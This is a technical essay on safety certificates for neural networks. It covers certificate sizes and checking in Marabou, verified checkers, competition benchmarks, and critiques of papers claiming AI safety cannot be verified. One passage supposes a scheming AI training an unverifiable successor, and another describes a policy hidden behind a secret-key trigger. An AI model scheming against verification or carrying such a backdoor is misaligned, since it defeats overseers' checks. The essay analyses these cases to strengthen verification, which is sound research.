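Writing the certificates added an average of 5.7% to Marabou's running time, and checking them usually took less time than the original search. The overhead is low partly because Marabou keeps only two vectors for each variable, one that justifies the current lower bound and one that justifies the current upper bound, and updates them when a bound improves. It does not save a proof of every bound it deduces by linear arithmetic, since there can be many thousands of them.

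The 5.7% figure leaves out some overhead. Isac and colleagues switched off several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds because they had not yet written the code to produce proofs for them. Marabou also simplifies each problem before it starts the certificate, so a mistake in that step could go unnoticed.

### Removing lemmas that the proof does not need

Besides leaves, a certificate contains lemmas about bounds, and each lemma needs its own proof vector. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) counted the vectors for leaves and lemmas together and found an average of 302,021 per certificate on the same aircraft networks. Each vector has one entry per equation, or roughly 600 for a network of this size. At eight bytes per entry, the average certificate would take nearly 1.5 gigabytes if the verifier stored every entry. Marabou had 16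 gigabytes of memory and ran out on 57 of the 180 claims.

Many of these lemmas are useless, because the verifier records them before it can determine which ones the proof will need. The 2025 paper removes them in two ways. The first, dependency analysis, works backward from each leaf. The contradiction at a leaf uses one bound for each variable in the combined equation, so the method keeps the lemmas that supplied those bounds, the lemmas that those lemmas needed, and so on. It deletes the rest as soon as the search finishes that part of the tree.

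Dependency minimization also removes lemmas that a proof uses but does not need. Suppose the largest possible left side at a leaf is −2, and one of the bounds used to compute it comes from a lemma that lowered a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. If the variable has coefficient 1, restoring the old limit raises the maximum to −1, which is still below zero, so the leaf has a valid proof without the lemma. The algorithm removes the lemmas that contribute least first, and stops when the remaining slack is too small to remove another.

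The table gives averages before and after applying both methods.

| Test | ReLUs | Proof vectors before | Proof vectors after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 8 s |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 65 to 198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 3 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
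| Types of wine | 64, plus 48 other switching units | 55,343 | 34,853 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

Dependency analysis alone made certificates small enough that the Marabou verifier no longer ran out of memory on any aircraft claim. It proved 107 of the claims, up from 82, and reached the five-hour time limit on the other 29. Adding dependency minimization made the average certificate even smaller, but Marabou then proved only 104 claims, ran out of memory on 11 and ran out of time on 21.

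Neither method removes leaves, because every case needs a proof. Lemmas must therefore have made up at least 82% of the vectors in the aircraft certificates, and the trees had at most about 53,000 leaves on average. A prover would need better splits or stronger proof steps to reduce the number of leaves.

Checking a result can take longer than producing it. For the digit classifier, before the researchers removed any lemmas, Marabou took an average of 1,278 seconds to verify a claim, and the checker took 1,633 seconds to confirm the result. With both methods, verification time rose to 1,583 seconds, but checking time fell to 266 seconds, so the total fell by more than a third.

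### Why these sizes do not predict the cost for larger networks

A full tree over 300 ReLUs would have 2^300 leaves, or about 2 × 10^90. The average aircraft certificate has 302,021 vectors, slightly more than the 2^18 leaves of a full tree over 18 ReLUs. Certificates are this small because the verifier rarely has to split on most of the units. When a claim limits the inputs to some range, many ReLUs are always on or always off in that range, and a bound calculation can often show this. Each split narrows the range further, so more units become always on or always off.

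The figure of 2^300 also overstates the worst case for these networks, because most patterns of on and off units cannot occur. Fifty units in one layer divide a five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 regions. Each later layer can divide each existing region into at most that many pieces, so six layers allow at most about 2 × 10^38 patterns. That is still far too many to list, but about 10^52 times fewer than 2^300.

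Extrapolating from the aircraft certificates by number of ReLUs overestimates the size of the digit classifier's certificates, which averaged 49,202 vectors. The aircraft certificates have about 1,000 vectors per ReLU, so if size grew in proportion to the number of ReLUs, the digit classifier, with 1,750, would need about 1.8 million vectors. If size grew exponentially, at the rate that takes a certificate from one vector to 302,021 over 300 ReLUs, it would need about 2^106. The researchers divided each digit claim into nine smaller ones, one for each wrong digit, so each certificate covers only part of the original claim, but nine certificates of average size still have only about 440,000 vectors in total.

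Both rules fail mainly because the length of a certificate depends on the claim as well as on the network. The digit claims concern small changes to a single image, whereas the aircraft claims cover wide ranges of positions and speeds. Training also affects the length, because it determines how many units a bound calculation can settle without a split.

These averages also exclude the hardest claims, because they cover only those that every version of the verifier solved. The original version ran out of time on 81 of the 189 claims about digits. Some of those 81 may be true and have much longer certificates.

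For a network with a billion ReLUs, the proportional rule predicts about a trillion vectors. Each would have about two billion entries, so the certificate could fill 16 billion terabytes. The exponential rule predicts a number of vectors about 18 million digits long. The measurements support neither prediction. A better experiment would train networks of increasing size on one task and measure how the certificate for the same claim grows.

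### Verified checkers and exact arithmetic

Marabou's own checker is an ordinary C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so a bug or rounding error could make it accept a bad certificate. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, wrote a replacement in Imandra, a system for writing programs and proving theorems about them in the same language. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved that it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. The British Safeguarded AI programme paid for part of the work.

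The soundness proof works up the tree from the leaves. At a leaf, Farkas's lemma shows that an accepted vector rules out every counterexample in that case. At a split, any counterexample to the parent case must belong to one of the two child cases, so if neither child has a counterexample, the parent has none either. Repeating this argument up to the root shows that the whole claim has no counterexample.

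Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 456 certificates, all smaller than five megabytes, and it accepted every one.

| Test | ReLUs | Finding the proof | C++ checker | Verified checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles | 137 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

The verified checker took hundreds to thousands of times as long as the C++ one, and nearly five times as long as the search for the proof. Part of the difference comes from exact arithmetic. Desmartin and colleagues also attribute some of it to storing data in simple lists, which they chose because lists are easy to reason about. They expect other data structures to make the checker much faster.

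If the same ratio held for the aircraft networks, where verification takes about 270 seconds, the verified checker would need around 20 minutes per claim. A developer could easily wait that long for a system where mistakes are dangerous. But this checker does not support lemmas about ReLUs, so the researchers turned them off in Marabou for the test. Without lemmas, a verifier may have to split many more times, which could make the aircraft certificates much larger. Isac and colleagues plan to add lemmas to the verified checker.

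Another way to avoid rounding errors is to write the certificate in exact fractions. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives checkers for such certificates. A solver can still use floating-point arithmetic during the search, as long as it converts its final answer to fractions. One example proves that max(0, *x*₁ − ¾) + max(0, *x*₂ − ¾) never exceeds ½ when both inputs are between 0 and 1. In that range, each ReLU is at most a quarter of its input. Adding these two inequalities to a quarter of *x*₁ ≤ 1 and a quarter of *x*₂ ≤ 1 proves the claim, so the certificate consists of the four multipliers 1, 1, ¼ and ¼.

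Gokavarapu also proves that a leaf never needs more than *d* + 1 non-zero multipliers, where *d* is the number of variables in the system of inequalities. The bound doesn't depend on how many inequalities the verifier has added, so it is useful when there are thousands of cuts. For the aircraft networks, though, *d* is about 600, roughly the number of entries that Marabou's vectors already have. The theorem doesn't limit the number of leaves or the number of digits in each fraction, so a certificate can still be very long.

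Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors from the certificate, but the certificate is about an ideal network, and the deployed network still rounds its calculations. A developer can allow for this if she can prove that the ideal network's output stays outside the forbidden set by a small margin, such as 0.001, and that rounding never moves the output that far. Isac and colleagues describe modelling the real implementation as an open challenge for the whole field.

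### The largest networks that verifiers attempt

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition is a good guide to the scale of current tools. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 benchmarks contain 553 networks and 3,618 claims.

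The largest network is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The time limit for its 18 claims is six hours in total, or 20 minutes each on average. Some other networks are also large but have very few inputs, which can make verification much easier. One set of image generators has up to 68 million parameters and five inputs, and another family has up to 67 million parameters and two inputs. The networks closest to current language models are much smaller. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters, and the network that classifies sentences has about 4,000.

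Many of the claims are about robustness, meaning that a classifier gives the same answer after any small change to a particular input. Others concern aircraft collision avoidance, power grids, or the stability of a machine controlled by a network. All of these have precise mathematical definitions. The benchmarks include claims that people thought were worth attempting, and the tools do not settle all of them.

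Tools in the competition must give a counterexample when they answer that a claim is false, but need no certificate when they answer that it is true. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one gains 10, which discourages guessing. But the organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept "true" unless the other tool has a valid counterexample. A wrong "true" can therefore go undetected if no tool finds a counterexample.

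One entrant, SobolBox, searches for the network's most extreme outputs and can answer "true" if none of them is forbidden. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, since the search can miss the worst output. Two people at Stony Brook University made vibecheck, which came second, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Its high score suggests that the code works well, but anyone who relied on the tool for a dangerous system would have good reason to want certificates from it.

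Tools that do write certificates handle much smaller networks. The 2025 tests by Isac and colleagues used every competition benchmark on which the certificate-writing version of Marabou ran reasonably well. The largest network was the digit classifier, with about 575,000 parameters. VGGNet16 has 240 times as many, and a language model with a hundred billion parameters has over 700 times as many as VGGNet16.

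Certificates also slow the verifier down. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that they use a lot of memory and that the verifier must switch off any optimisation it cannot justify in a proof. The paper proposes two-part certificates. One part proves the claim for a smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network allows every output the original can produce.

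For example, suppose a network outputs max(0, 2*x*) + max(0, 3*x*) for *x* between 0 and 1, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 7. For these inputs the first ReLU is never larger than the second, so the output is at most 2 max(0, 3*x*). This simpler network has one ReLU and never exceeds 6, which proves the claim. The method helps most when many units do similar things and the claim leaves room for the error introduced by combining them. The work is still in progress, but it suggests more generally that knowing what a network's parts do could make its proof shorter.

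### Whether understanding a network shortens its proof

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network's weights implement. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to write shorter proofs about 151 small transformers they had trained to output the largest number in a short list. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each consisting of a program that calculates a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy from its weights and a mathematical argument that the bound is correct. They measured a proof's length by how much computation its program needs.

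An accuracy bound is weaker than a safety claim because it allows some wrong answers. A bound of 100% would be a safety claim in which every wrong answer is a forbidden output.

The simplest strategy runs the transformer on every list and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63 it requires 64^4 runs, or about 16.8 million. A shorter proof can use the way these transformers find the largest number. Their attention gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies the most heavily weighted number to the output.

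A proof based on this algorithm can check combinations of three values instead of running the transformer on whole lists. Each combination has a possible largest number, a smaller number that might interfere with it, and a wrong output, so there are 64^3 combinations, or about 262,000. For each, the proof calculates how much the smaller number could push the transformer toward the wrong output, then assumes that the rest of the list is as harmful as possible. If the right output still scores higher, it does so for every list of that kind. The worst cases for different positions may never occur together, so the proof can fail to count some lists that the transformer gets right.

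Gross and colleagues shortened the proofs further by replacing the weights with simpler approximations. For example, a table of attention scores for every pair of numbers might nearly follow the rule that the score rises steadily with the size of the number. The proof can then use the rule instead of the table if it also bounds the difference between them.

They found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and that strategies based on a more accurate account of the network gave better bounds. But the shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, mainly because the approximations left out part of the weights.

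This leftover part looks like random noise, and bounding it tightly takes a lot of computation. Suppose that an approximation leaves 10,000 errors of size 0.001. If their signs are effectively random, the errors mostly cancel and their sum is about 0.1. A proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for a sum of 10. If the right output leads by 1, the network gives the right answer, but that bound is too loose to prove it. Adding up the actual errors would fix this, but the approximation was meant to avoid that work.

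The problem gets worse when a calculation has several steps, because each step can enlarge the errors from the one before. If every layer could at most double an error, a proof that assumed the worst at each layer would have to allow for a millionfold increase over 20 layers. In the real network, the errors would probably cancel at every layer. The prover must therefore choose between a long proof that follows the errors in detail and a short one whose bound may be useless. An estimate that treated the errors as random would avoid this choice, but it would not be a proof.

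The noise in a trained network is a different obstacle from the Cook–Reckhow theorem. Nobody has shown that it forces every proof to be long, and a prover may find structure in it that people have missed. But understanding the main algorithm does not seem to be enough, because a small effect left out of the explanation can still ruin the bound.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to networks with a hidden layer of ReLUs. Their networks combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so a network has only 14,400 possible inputs. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful accuracy bound. A more complete explanation gave a proof that ran three times as fast as trying every input and showed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. A threefold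 saving is minor when trying every input is already easy, and it would make no difference for a network with 2^6272 inputs. For larger networks, the saving would have to grow with the number of inputs.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for a shorter proof about a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. They found that the summed outputs of the units in its ReLU layer approximate the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. Standard error bounds for such approximations let a proof bound the whole layer at once, in time proportional to the number of weights, without running every unit on every input. The method works because training had spread the rectangles fairly evenly under the curve. Researchers would have to find a comparable regularity in a large language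 model before they could shorten proofs about it in the same way.

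## From some networks to the network being deployed

Nobody has written a certificate for a network close to the size of a language model, so we cannot tell from measurements whether such a network has a short safety proof. Critics usually rely on theorems about whole classes of systems instead. But premise 3 is about the single system that people want to deploy, and applying a theorem about a class to that system requires a further argument.

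Premise 2, that every proof system leaves some true safety claims without a short proof, does not imply premise 3. Nearly all the safety claims anyone cares about could still have short proofs, as the claim about the toy network from the introduction does.

"Every method fails on some safe system" also does not imply "there is one safe system on which every method fails", because each method may fail on a different system. Neither statement is about the particular system that a developer has just trained. To defend premise 3, a critic has to specify a claim, a proof system such as Lean, and a proof length that the developer can handle, say 10^15 symbols. The critic then has to argue that the shortest proof of that claim in that proof system is longer.

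### Worst-case inputs and worst-case networks

*The Alignment Trap* proves its coNP-completeness result with a construction much like the one used for the network *N*. It turns a Boolean formula into a policy, a rule that maps inputs to actions. The policy is safe on the assignments that make the formula true and unsafe on the rest, so it is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is a tautology.

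To apply this to advanced AI, the paper assumes that such systems are highly expressive, meaning that their architecture could implement policies like this one. But a safety claim is about one setting of the architecture's weights, and some settings are easy to verify. If every weight and bias is zero, for example, the network gives the same output for every input, so a single run settles whether it is safe. Training produces a different setting, and we can't tell whether that setting is hard to verify just from the fact that some settings are.

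The paper answers the objection that worst-case results are too pessimistic by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals will seek out edge cases, "effectively turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario", and that a single failure could be catastrophic. These are good reasons to require safety claims to cover every input, which they already do. But the theorem's worst case is the worst policy, and an adversary who picks the worst input does not change the policy. The hundred-layer sawtooth network, for example, has a hundred-step proof that covers every input between 0 and 1, including any an adversary would choose.

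The worst case over networks would matter more if an adversary chose the weights, for example if a scheming AI system trained its own successor. The adversary could then try to produce a network that nobody can verify. A developer who insists on a certificate would reject that network, so she might lose a useful system but would not deploy a dangerous one.

*The Alignment Trap* applies a result about a class of systems to individual systems. It closes by arguing that, because of coNP-completeness, nobody could finish verifying a complex AI within the lifetime of the universe. The theorem gives no running time for any one system, and it does not imply that the complex systems are the ones that are hard to verify. The paper also lists systems that are safe by construction as a way forward, which leaves open the possibility that its conclusion does not apply to some capable systems.

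### Giving up completeness

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* derives a trilemma in which no verification method can be at once sound (accept only true claims), complete (accept every true claim) and tractable (finish in polynomial time).

The proof is that a method with all three properties would answer every safety question correctly in polynomial time, but some specifications are PSPACE-hard to check even for one fixed, finite environment. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If such a method existed, P would equal PSPACE, which few complexity theorists believe. If the method has to cover every possible finite environment at once, the question is undecidable, so no method succeeds even with unlimited time.

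The contradiction arises only because a complete method must answer the hard questions. A method that doesn't have to be complete can easily be both sound and fast, for example by rejecting everything.

Guaranteed safe AI gives up completeness. A developer deploys a system only if a certificate arrives within her budget, so some safe systems never get one and stay unused. The DNA synthesis service in the example would turn away some harmless orders because nobody could prove in time that they were harmless. The *Unverifiability* paper makes the same observation about proof-carrying code, where an agent cannot carry out a safe action if the action's proof exceeds the allowed complexity.

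The trilemma doesn't establish how much of a burden this is. If one in ten of the systems capable enough to be useful has a short proof, a developer might have to try about ten designs. If none has one, insisting on a certificate amounts to banning useful systems.

The paper does not extend its result from the class of systems to any particular one. It accepts that exhaustive search could in principle certify any one finite system, and that some specifications are tractable. It concludes that whether a particular deployed system ever has a true property that a verifier cannot certify is "an empirical question".

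For systems that modify themselves, however, the paper does go from a result about some programs to a claim about a given system. It proves that if an update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and some further conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will change whether it is safe. It concludes that a given system's future safety can be certified only once its behaviour has stopped changing.

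This doesn't follow, as a small example shows. In this example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the update rule depends on the current program's answer to 0. If that answer is even, the new version adds 2 to each of the current program's answers. If it is odd, or if there is no answer, the new version never answers anything. This rule meets the theorem's conditions because it makes the program that always answers 1 unsafe. But the program that always answers 0 becomes one that always answers 2, then 4, and so on. Its behaviour changes at every update, and a two-line induction proves that every version is safe.

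### Complicated systems with simple proofs

A different argument starts from the amount of information in a system's behaviour. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

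*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies this to cases that each consist of an input, an output and the policy the output should obey. Hasan assumes that a fixed fraction of all strings of a given length encode compliant cases, which guarantees that there are compliant cases of arbitrarily high complexity. He proves that, for any sound formal system and any large enough *n*, the system cannot prove that any particular case both complies and has complexity above *n*. He infers that no fixed formal system can certify every compliant case above a given complexity.

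The proof follows an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose a system could prove that some string has complexity above a billion bits. A short program could search through the system's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the string. The program needs about thirty bits to store the number one billion, plus a fixed amount for the search. So it describes the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which contradicts what the system proved.

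The theorem is correct, but the inference from it is not. The system cannot prove that the case has high complexity, but a certificate of compliance doesn't need to mention complexity. Suppose a case complies if its encoding begins with 0. Half of all strings comply, so Hasan's assumption holds, and many of them have very high complexity. Yet a checker can confirm that any of them complies by reading its first bit.

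The same is true of networks. Suppose a network with a billion random weights feeds its output into the toy network from the introduction, whose output never exceeds 1 for any input. Even the shortest description of the combined network is very long, yet the proof that its output never exceeds 1 does not mention the billion weights. Besides showing that a network is complicated, a critic therefore has to show that the complicated part affects whether the claim is true and that no short argument can summarise its effect.

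Hasan does not apply his result to any particular AI system. He recommends that systems attach a proof of compliance to each output, but if his inference were right, some compliant outputs would have no such proof that a fixed checker could accept.

### Claims that are almost all hard to prove

Cryptography better supports premise 3, because it provides families of networks for which almost every true claim of a certain kind may lack a short proof. A pseudorandom generator is a function that turns a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. Let *G* be a generator that turns *n* bits into 2*n* bits.

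We can write *G* as a ReLU network, because a few ReLUs can perform each logical operation on numbers that are 0 or 1:

- "not *a*" is 1 − *a*
- "*a* and *b*" is max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
- "exactly one of *a* and *b*" is *a* + *b* − 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

One candidate comes from Oded Goldreich. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025) describes a version in which each output bit depends on five bits of the seed. The generator adds the first three bits to the product of the other two and outputs 1 if the total is odd, and 0 otherwise. If the five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the total is 1 + 0 + 1 + (1 × 1) = 3, so the output bit is 1. Computing each output bit takes four ReLUs if connections may skip layers.

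Suppose we choose a string *y* of 2*n* bits by flipping coins, and claim that the network never outputs *y*. To put this claim in the usual form, we can give the network a single output. We start at 0, subtract the distance between each bit of *G*'s output and the matching bit of *y*, and add the same input terms as in *N* to penalise fractions. The result is 0 if the inputs form a seed that produces *y*, and negative otherwise. With *n* = 100, this network needs about a thousand ReLUs, fewer than the digit classifier in the previous section.

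The claim is almost certainly true. There are only 2^*n* seeds, so *G* can output at most 2^*n* of the 2^(2*n*) possible strings, and a random *y* is one of them with probability at most 2^(−*n*). For *n* = 100, that is less than one in 10^30.

This calculation shows that the claim is true for nearly every *y*, but doesn't prove it for the *y* we chose. We could prove it by running the network on all 2^100 seeds. A shorter proof would need some property that every output has and *y* lacks.

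If every output bit were a simple sum of seed bits, we could use linear algebra to find such a property, and so a proof, for every *y* that the network never outputs. For example, suppose that three of the output bits record whether *x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₂ + *x*₃ and *x*₁ + *x*₃ are odd. Each seed bit appears twice, so an even number of these output bits are 1 whatever the seed. The network therefore cannot output any *y* with an odd number of 1s in those places. The product in Goldreich's rule is there to prevent such proofs.

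In 1997 Steven Rudich defined a property of generators that would make nearly all such claims hard to prove (Tzameret and Zhang, 2023, *Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness*). The property concerns checkers that read a string together with a hint and never accept a string the generator can output, whatever the hint. A generator produces demi-bits if, for some constant ε > 0, every such checker of size below 2^(*n*^ε) accepts only a tiny fraction of all strings, even with the best possible hints.

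Any proof system gives a checker of this kind, where the hint is a proof, up to some fixed length, that the network never outputs *y*. Because the system proves only true claims, the checker never accepts an output of the generator. So if *G* produces demi-bits, then for large *n* almost none of these claims has a polynomial-size proof in any given proof system, although almost all of them are true.

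Rudich conjectured that generators with a somewhat stronger property exist. Those generators would also produce demi-bits, and we could lengthen their output to any polynomial length, including 2*n* bits. For demi-bits alone, Tzameret and Zhang proved that a generator with one extra output bit can be turned into one with *n*^*c* extra bits, for any *c* below 1. Nobody knows whether every such generator can be extended to 2*n* bits. But the argument works with a much shorter output. A generator that turns 10,000 bits into 10,100 would still make the claim true with probability at least 1 − 2^(−100).

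For some generators, every true claim of this kind may be hard to prove. A generator *G* is a proof complexity generator for a given proof system if, for every string *y*, the system has no short proof that *G* never outputs *y*. Jan Krajíček introduced such generators, as did Alekhnovich, Ben-Sasson, Razborov and Wigderson, who studied them as a form of pseudorandomness aimed at proof systems. Ren and colleagues prove that demi-bits with enough extra output would give a proof complexity generator for every proof system.

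They also present a shorter route by Rahul Ilango, which starts from a generator *G* with *m* output bits:

1. Choose 30*m* random strings of *m* bits, called shifts. Shifting a string means flipping its bits wherever the shift has a 1.
2. Build a new generator that takes a seed and a number *i*, runs *G* on the seed, and applies shift number *i* to the result.
3. Suppose that the claim "the new generator never outputs *z*" has a short proof. Fixing *i* in that proof shows that *G* never outputs *z* shifted by shift number *i*. All 30*m* shifted versions of *z* then have short proofs too.
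4. If *G* produces demi-bits, almost no strings have such proofs. With this many random shifts, it is nearly certain that every *z* has at least one shifted version without a short proof. So no claim about the new generator has a short proof.

Which shifts work depends on the proof system, so this agrees with the earlier point that no single claim is hard for every system.

Nobody has proved that demi-bits exist. If they do, NP and coNP differ, so premise 3 needs a stronger assumption here than premise 2 does. The algorithm that OpenAI announced for satisfiability need not rule them out, because a subexponential running time can still exceed 2^(*n*^ε). Researchers have proved some unconditional results for particular proof systems. Ren and colleagues mention lower bounds for colouring random graphs, and the host's seating problem is a colouring problem with guests as points and tables as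 colours.

It is therefore risky to assume that hard claims are rare. In the right family of networks, a developer who picked a claim at random would almost always get a true one that she could not prove. But the conjecture is again about large *n* and gives no proof length for the network with a thousand ReLUs.

### Hidden flaws and unprovable safety

The generator also helps distinguish a flaw that is hard to find from safety that is hard to prove, which people often confuse. Suppose one developer picks a secret seed and sets *y* to *G*'s output on that seed, while another picks *y* by flipping coins. Since *G* is pseudorandom, no fast program can reliably tell their networks apart.

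The first network is unsafe. Its flaw is hard to find, but anyone who knows the seed can demonstrate it with a single run. The second network is almost certainly safe, but there may be no short proof of this. Rudich's definition concerns only the difficulty of proving safety. As Tzameret and Zhang point out, a checker could confirm that *y* is an output by taking the seed as its hint, so a useful definition has to require evidence that *y* is not an output.

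A flaw can be hard to find even in a family where safety is easy to prove. Suppose a network multiplies two whole numbers greater than 1, and the claim is that it never outputs a certain 600-digit number. If the number is the product of two large primes, the claim is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find the counterexample on an ordinary computer. If the number is prime, the claim is true and has a short proof, because every prime has a short certificate of primality. So the difficulty of finding attacks on a system is not evidence that its safety proof would be long.

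Conversely, if safety proofs for a family of networks are long in every proof system, no fast algorithm can find a flaw in every unsafe member. If one could, a record of its failed run on a safe member, together with a proof that the algorithm works, would be a short proof that the member is safe.

Another theorem in *The Alignment Trap* depends on this distinction. The paper describes a policy with a secret key that causes a catastrophe whenever the first bit of a pseudorandom function of the input is 1, and argues that nobody can verify such a policy without exponential work. But by the paper's own account, this happens for about half of all inputs, so someone who tries twenty random inputs will miss the flaw only about one time in a million. A rarer trigger would make the flaw much harder to find, but the policy would still be unsafe, so it could not show that safe policies lack certificates.

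### Whether trained networks resemble generators

The claim that *G* never outputs *y* is true by chance. There are far more strings than seeds, and *y* happened not to be one of the outputs. Cryptographers choose *G* so that its outputs share no simple property, and the coin flips ensure that *y* is unrelated to *G*.

A developer's claim is usually different. She trained the network on data with regularities, rewarded it for following them, and expects the claim to be true as a result. If the claim is true for a reason, a prover may be able to turn that reason into a proof. The bounds on aircraft and digit networks work roughly this way, since many of the ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the region the claim covers.

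But training also leaves detail that nobody can explain. In the work on compact proofs, the short proofs were weak because of residue that looked like noise. If a network is safe only because thousands of small errors happen to cancel on every input, its safety is closer to that of *y*.

A second candidate generator in Ren and colleagues' paper makes this worry more concrete. Its output bits are simple sums of seed bits, except that a small fraction of the outputs are flipped, and the seed determines which. Linear algebra would prove every true claim if there were no flips, but the conjecture is that with them almost no claim has a short proof. A simple rule with a little noise may therefore be as hard to reason about as a complicated rule. The comparison to a trained network is loose, because a proof about this generator has to allow for every possible pattern of flips, whereas a trained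 network's noise is fixed in its weights, where a prover can read it.

A short proof can give a fairly good bound on the total error from a fixed grid of random errors. Suppose the grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and each entry is +1 or −1 unit at random. An input assigns +1 or −1 to every row and every column. The total error is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the values of its row and column. The table shows what we know about the largest total error over all 2^2000 inputs.

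| Argument | Result |
|---|---|
| Add up the sizes of the errors | At most 1,000,000 units |
| Calculate the matrix's largest singular value, a measure of how much it can stretch a vector | At most about 63,000 units |
| Count the inputs and bound the chance that any of them exceeds a limit | At most 55,000 units for almost every table |
| Pick the column values freely, then match each row's value to the sign of its sum | At least about 25,000 units for some input |

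If the network stays safe with any error below 70,000 units, the second argument gives a short proof. If it can tolerate only 55,000, the claim is still true for almost every table, but the third argument doesn't prove it for the table in the network. A proof for that table may have to be much longer. The safety margin can therefore matter as much as the amount of noise, at least in a single layer.

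A system does not resemble the generator example just because it is generally capable. An AI agent that runs any program a user gives it can compute *G*, but the user also chooses *y*, and she can choose one whose seed she knows. The claim that no such program will ever trigger a forbidden action is then false, and she has the counterexample.

To test how much training makes networks easier to certify, researchers could train networks of increasing size on real data and matching networks on the same inputs with random labels, which can only be memorised. They could then try to certify claims with similar margins about both. If certificates grew much more slowly for the networks trained on real data, training would be producing structure that proofs can use. Equal growth would mean that the regularities in the data were not helping the prover. Researchers could also remove small weights from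 a trained network and see whether its certificates shrink while its performance stays the same.

One certificate of manageable length refutes premise 3 for the network it covers, but a failed search for a certificate does not establish the premise. A critic could try to establish it by proving a lower bound on proof length, but the known bounds do not apply to proof systems as strong as Lean. The alternative is to show by reduction that short proofs about networks trained on ordinary tasks would give short proofs about a generator like *G*. None of the three impossibility papers attempts this. Their theorems leave premise 3 possible for any given network, but give little reason to think it true of one trained to do a useful job.

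## Building systems that come with a short proof

Premise 4 is that developers finish the system before they look for a proof. If they can still change the system, they can sometimes shorten the proof without changing what the system does. The toy network from the introduction outputs max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1), and a verifier that bounds each ReLU separately has to split cases to prove that the output never exceeds 1. The network 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, *x*)) computes the same function with the same number of ReLUs, and the verifier can prove the same bound without splitting cases. The inner ReLU is at least 0, so the outer one is between 0 and 1, and so is the output.

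### Searching for a system and a proof together

The objection from proof length denies this statement, for every polynomial *p*:

- For every safe system *s*, there is a proof of length at most *p*(|*s*|) that *s* is safe, where |*s*| is the size of *s*.

A developer who can choose her system needs only this one, where *B* is the longest proof she can handle:

- There is a useful system *s* with a proof of length at most *B* that *s* is safe.

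If NP and coNP differ, the first statement is false in every proof system. The second can still be true, because one system with one proof is enough.

The developer's problem also moves to a different complexity class. Whether a given network is safe is a coNP question. Suppose instead that she asks whether any useful system of at most *n* bits has a safety proof of at most *B* bits, and that she can measure usefulness quickly, for example by a score on a fixed set of tasks. This question is in NP if *n* and *B* count toward the size of the problem, because the system and its proof are short evidence for a yes. The search may still be very hard, but better AI can speed it up.

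A gate that admits only systems with an accepted proof is incomplete but sound, and it stays sound however many designs a developer tries, because a false claim has no proof. If she instead ran a safety test on a million designs and kept one that passed, that design might have passed by luck.

A safe network without a short safety proof can compute the same function as a network that has one. One example starts with the network *N* built from a logical formula in which no clause repeats a variable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, *N* never exceeds −1, but for some formulas there may be no short proof of this. Adding one ReLU changes the output to min(*N*, −½), which is always negative, and proving that requires only the last step of the computation. When the formula is unsatisfiable, the two networks agree on every input.

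The short proof is about the twin, not *N*, so it does not contradict the Cook–Reckhow theorem. To turn it into a proof about *N*, we would have to prove that the two networks always agree, which is as hard as proving that *N* is safe. The developer doesn't need to know whether they agree, because the twin is safe even if the formula is satisfiable. In that case, the twin differs from *N* only where *N*'s output is above −½.

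### Programs written together with their proofs

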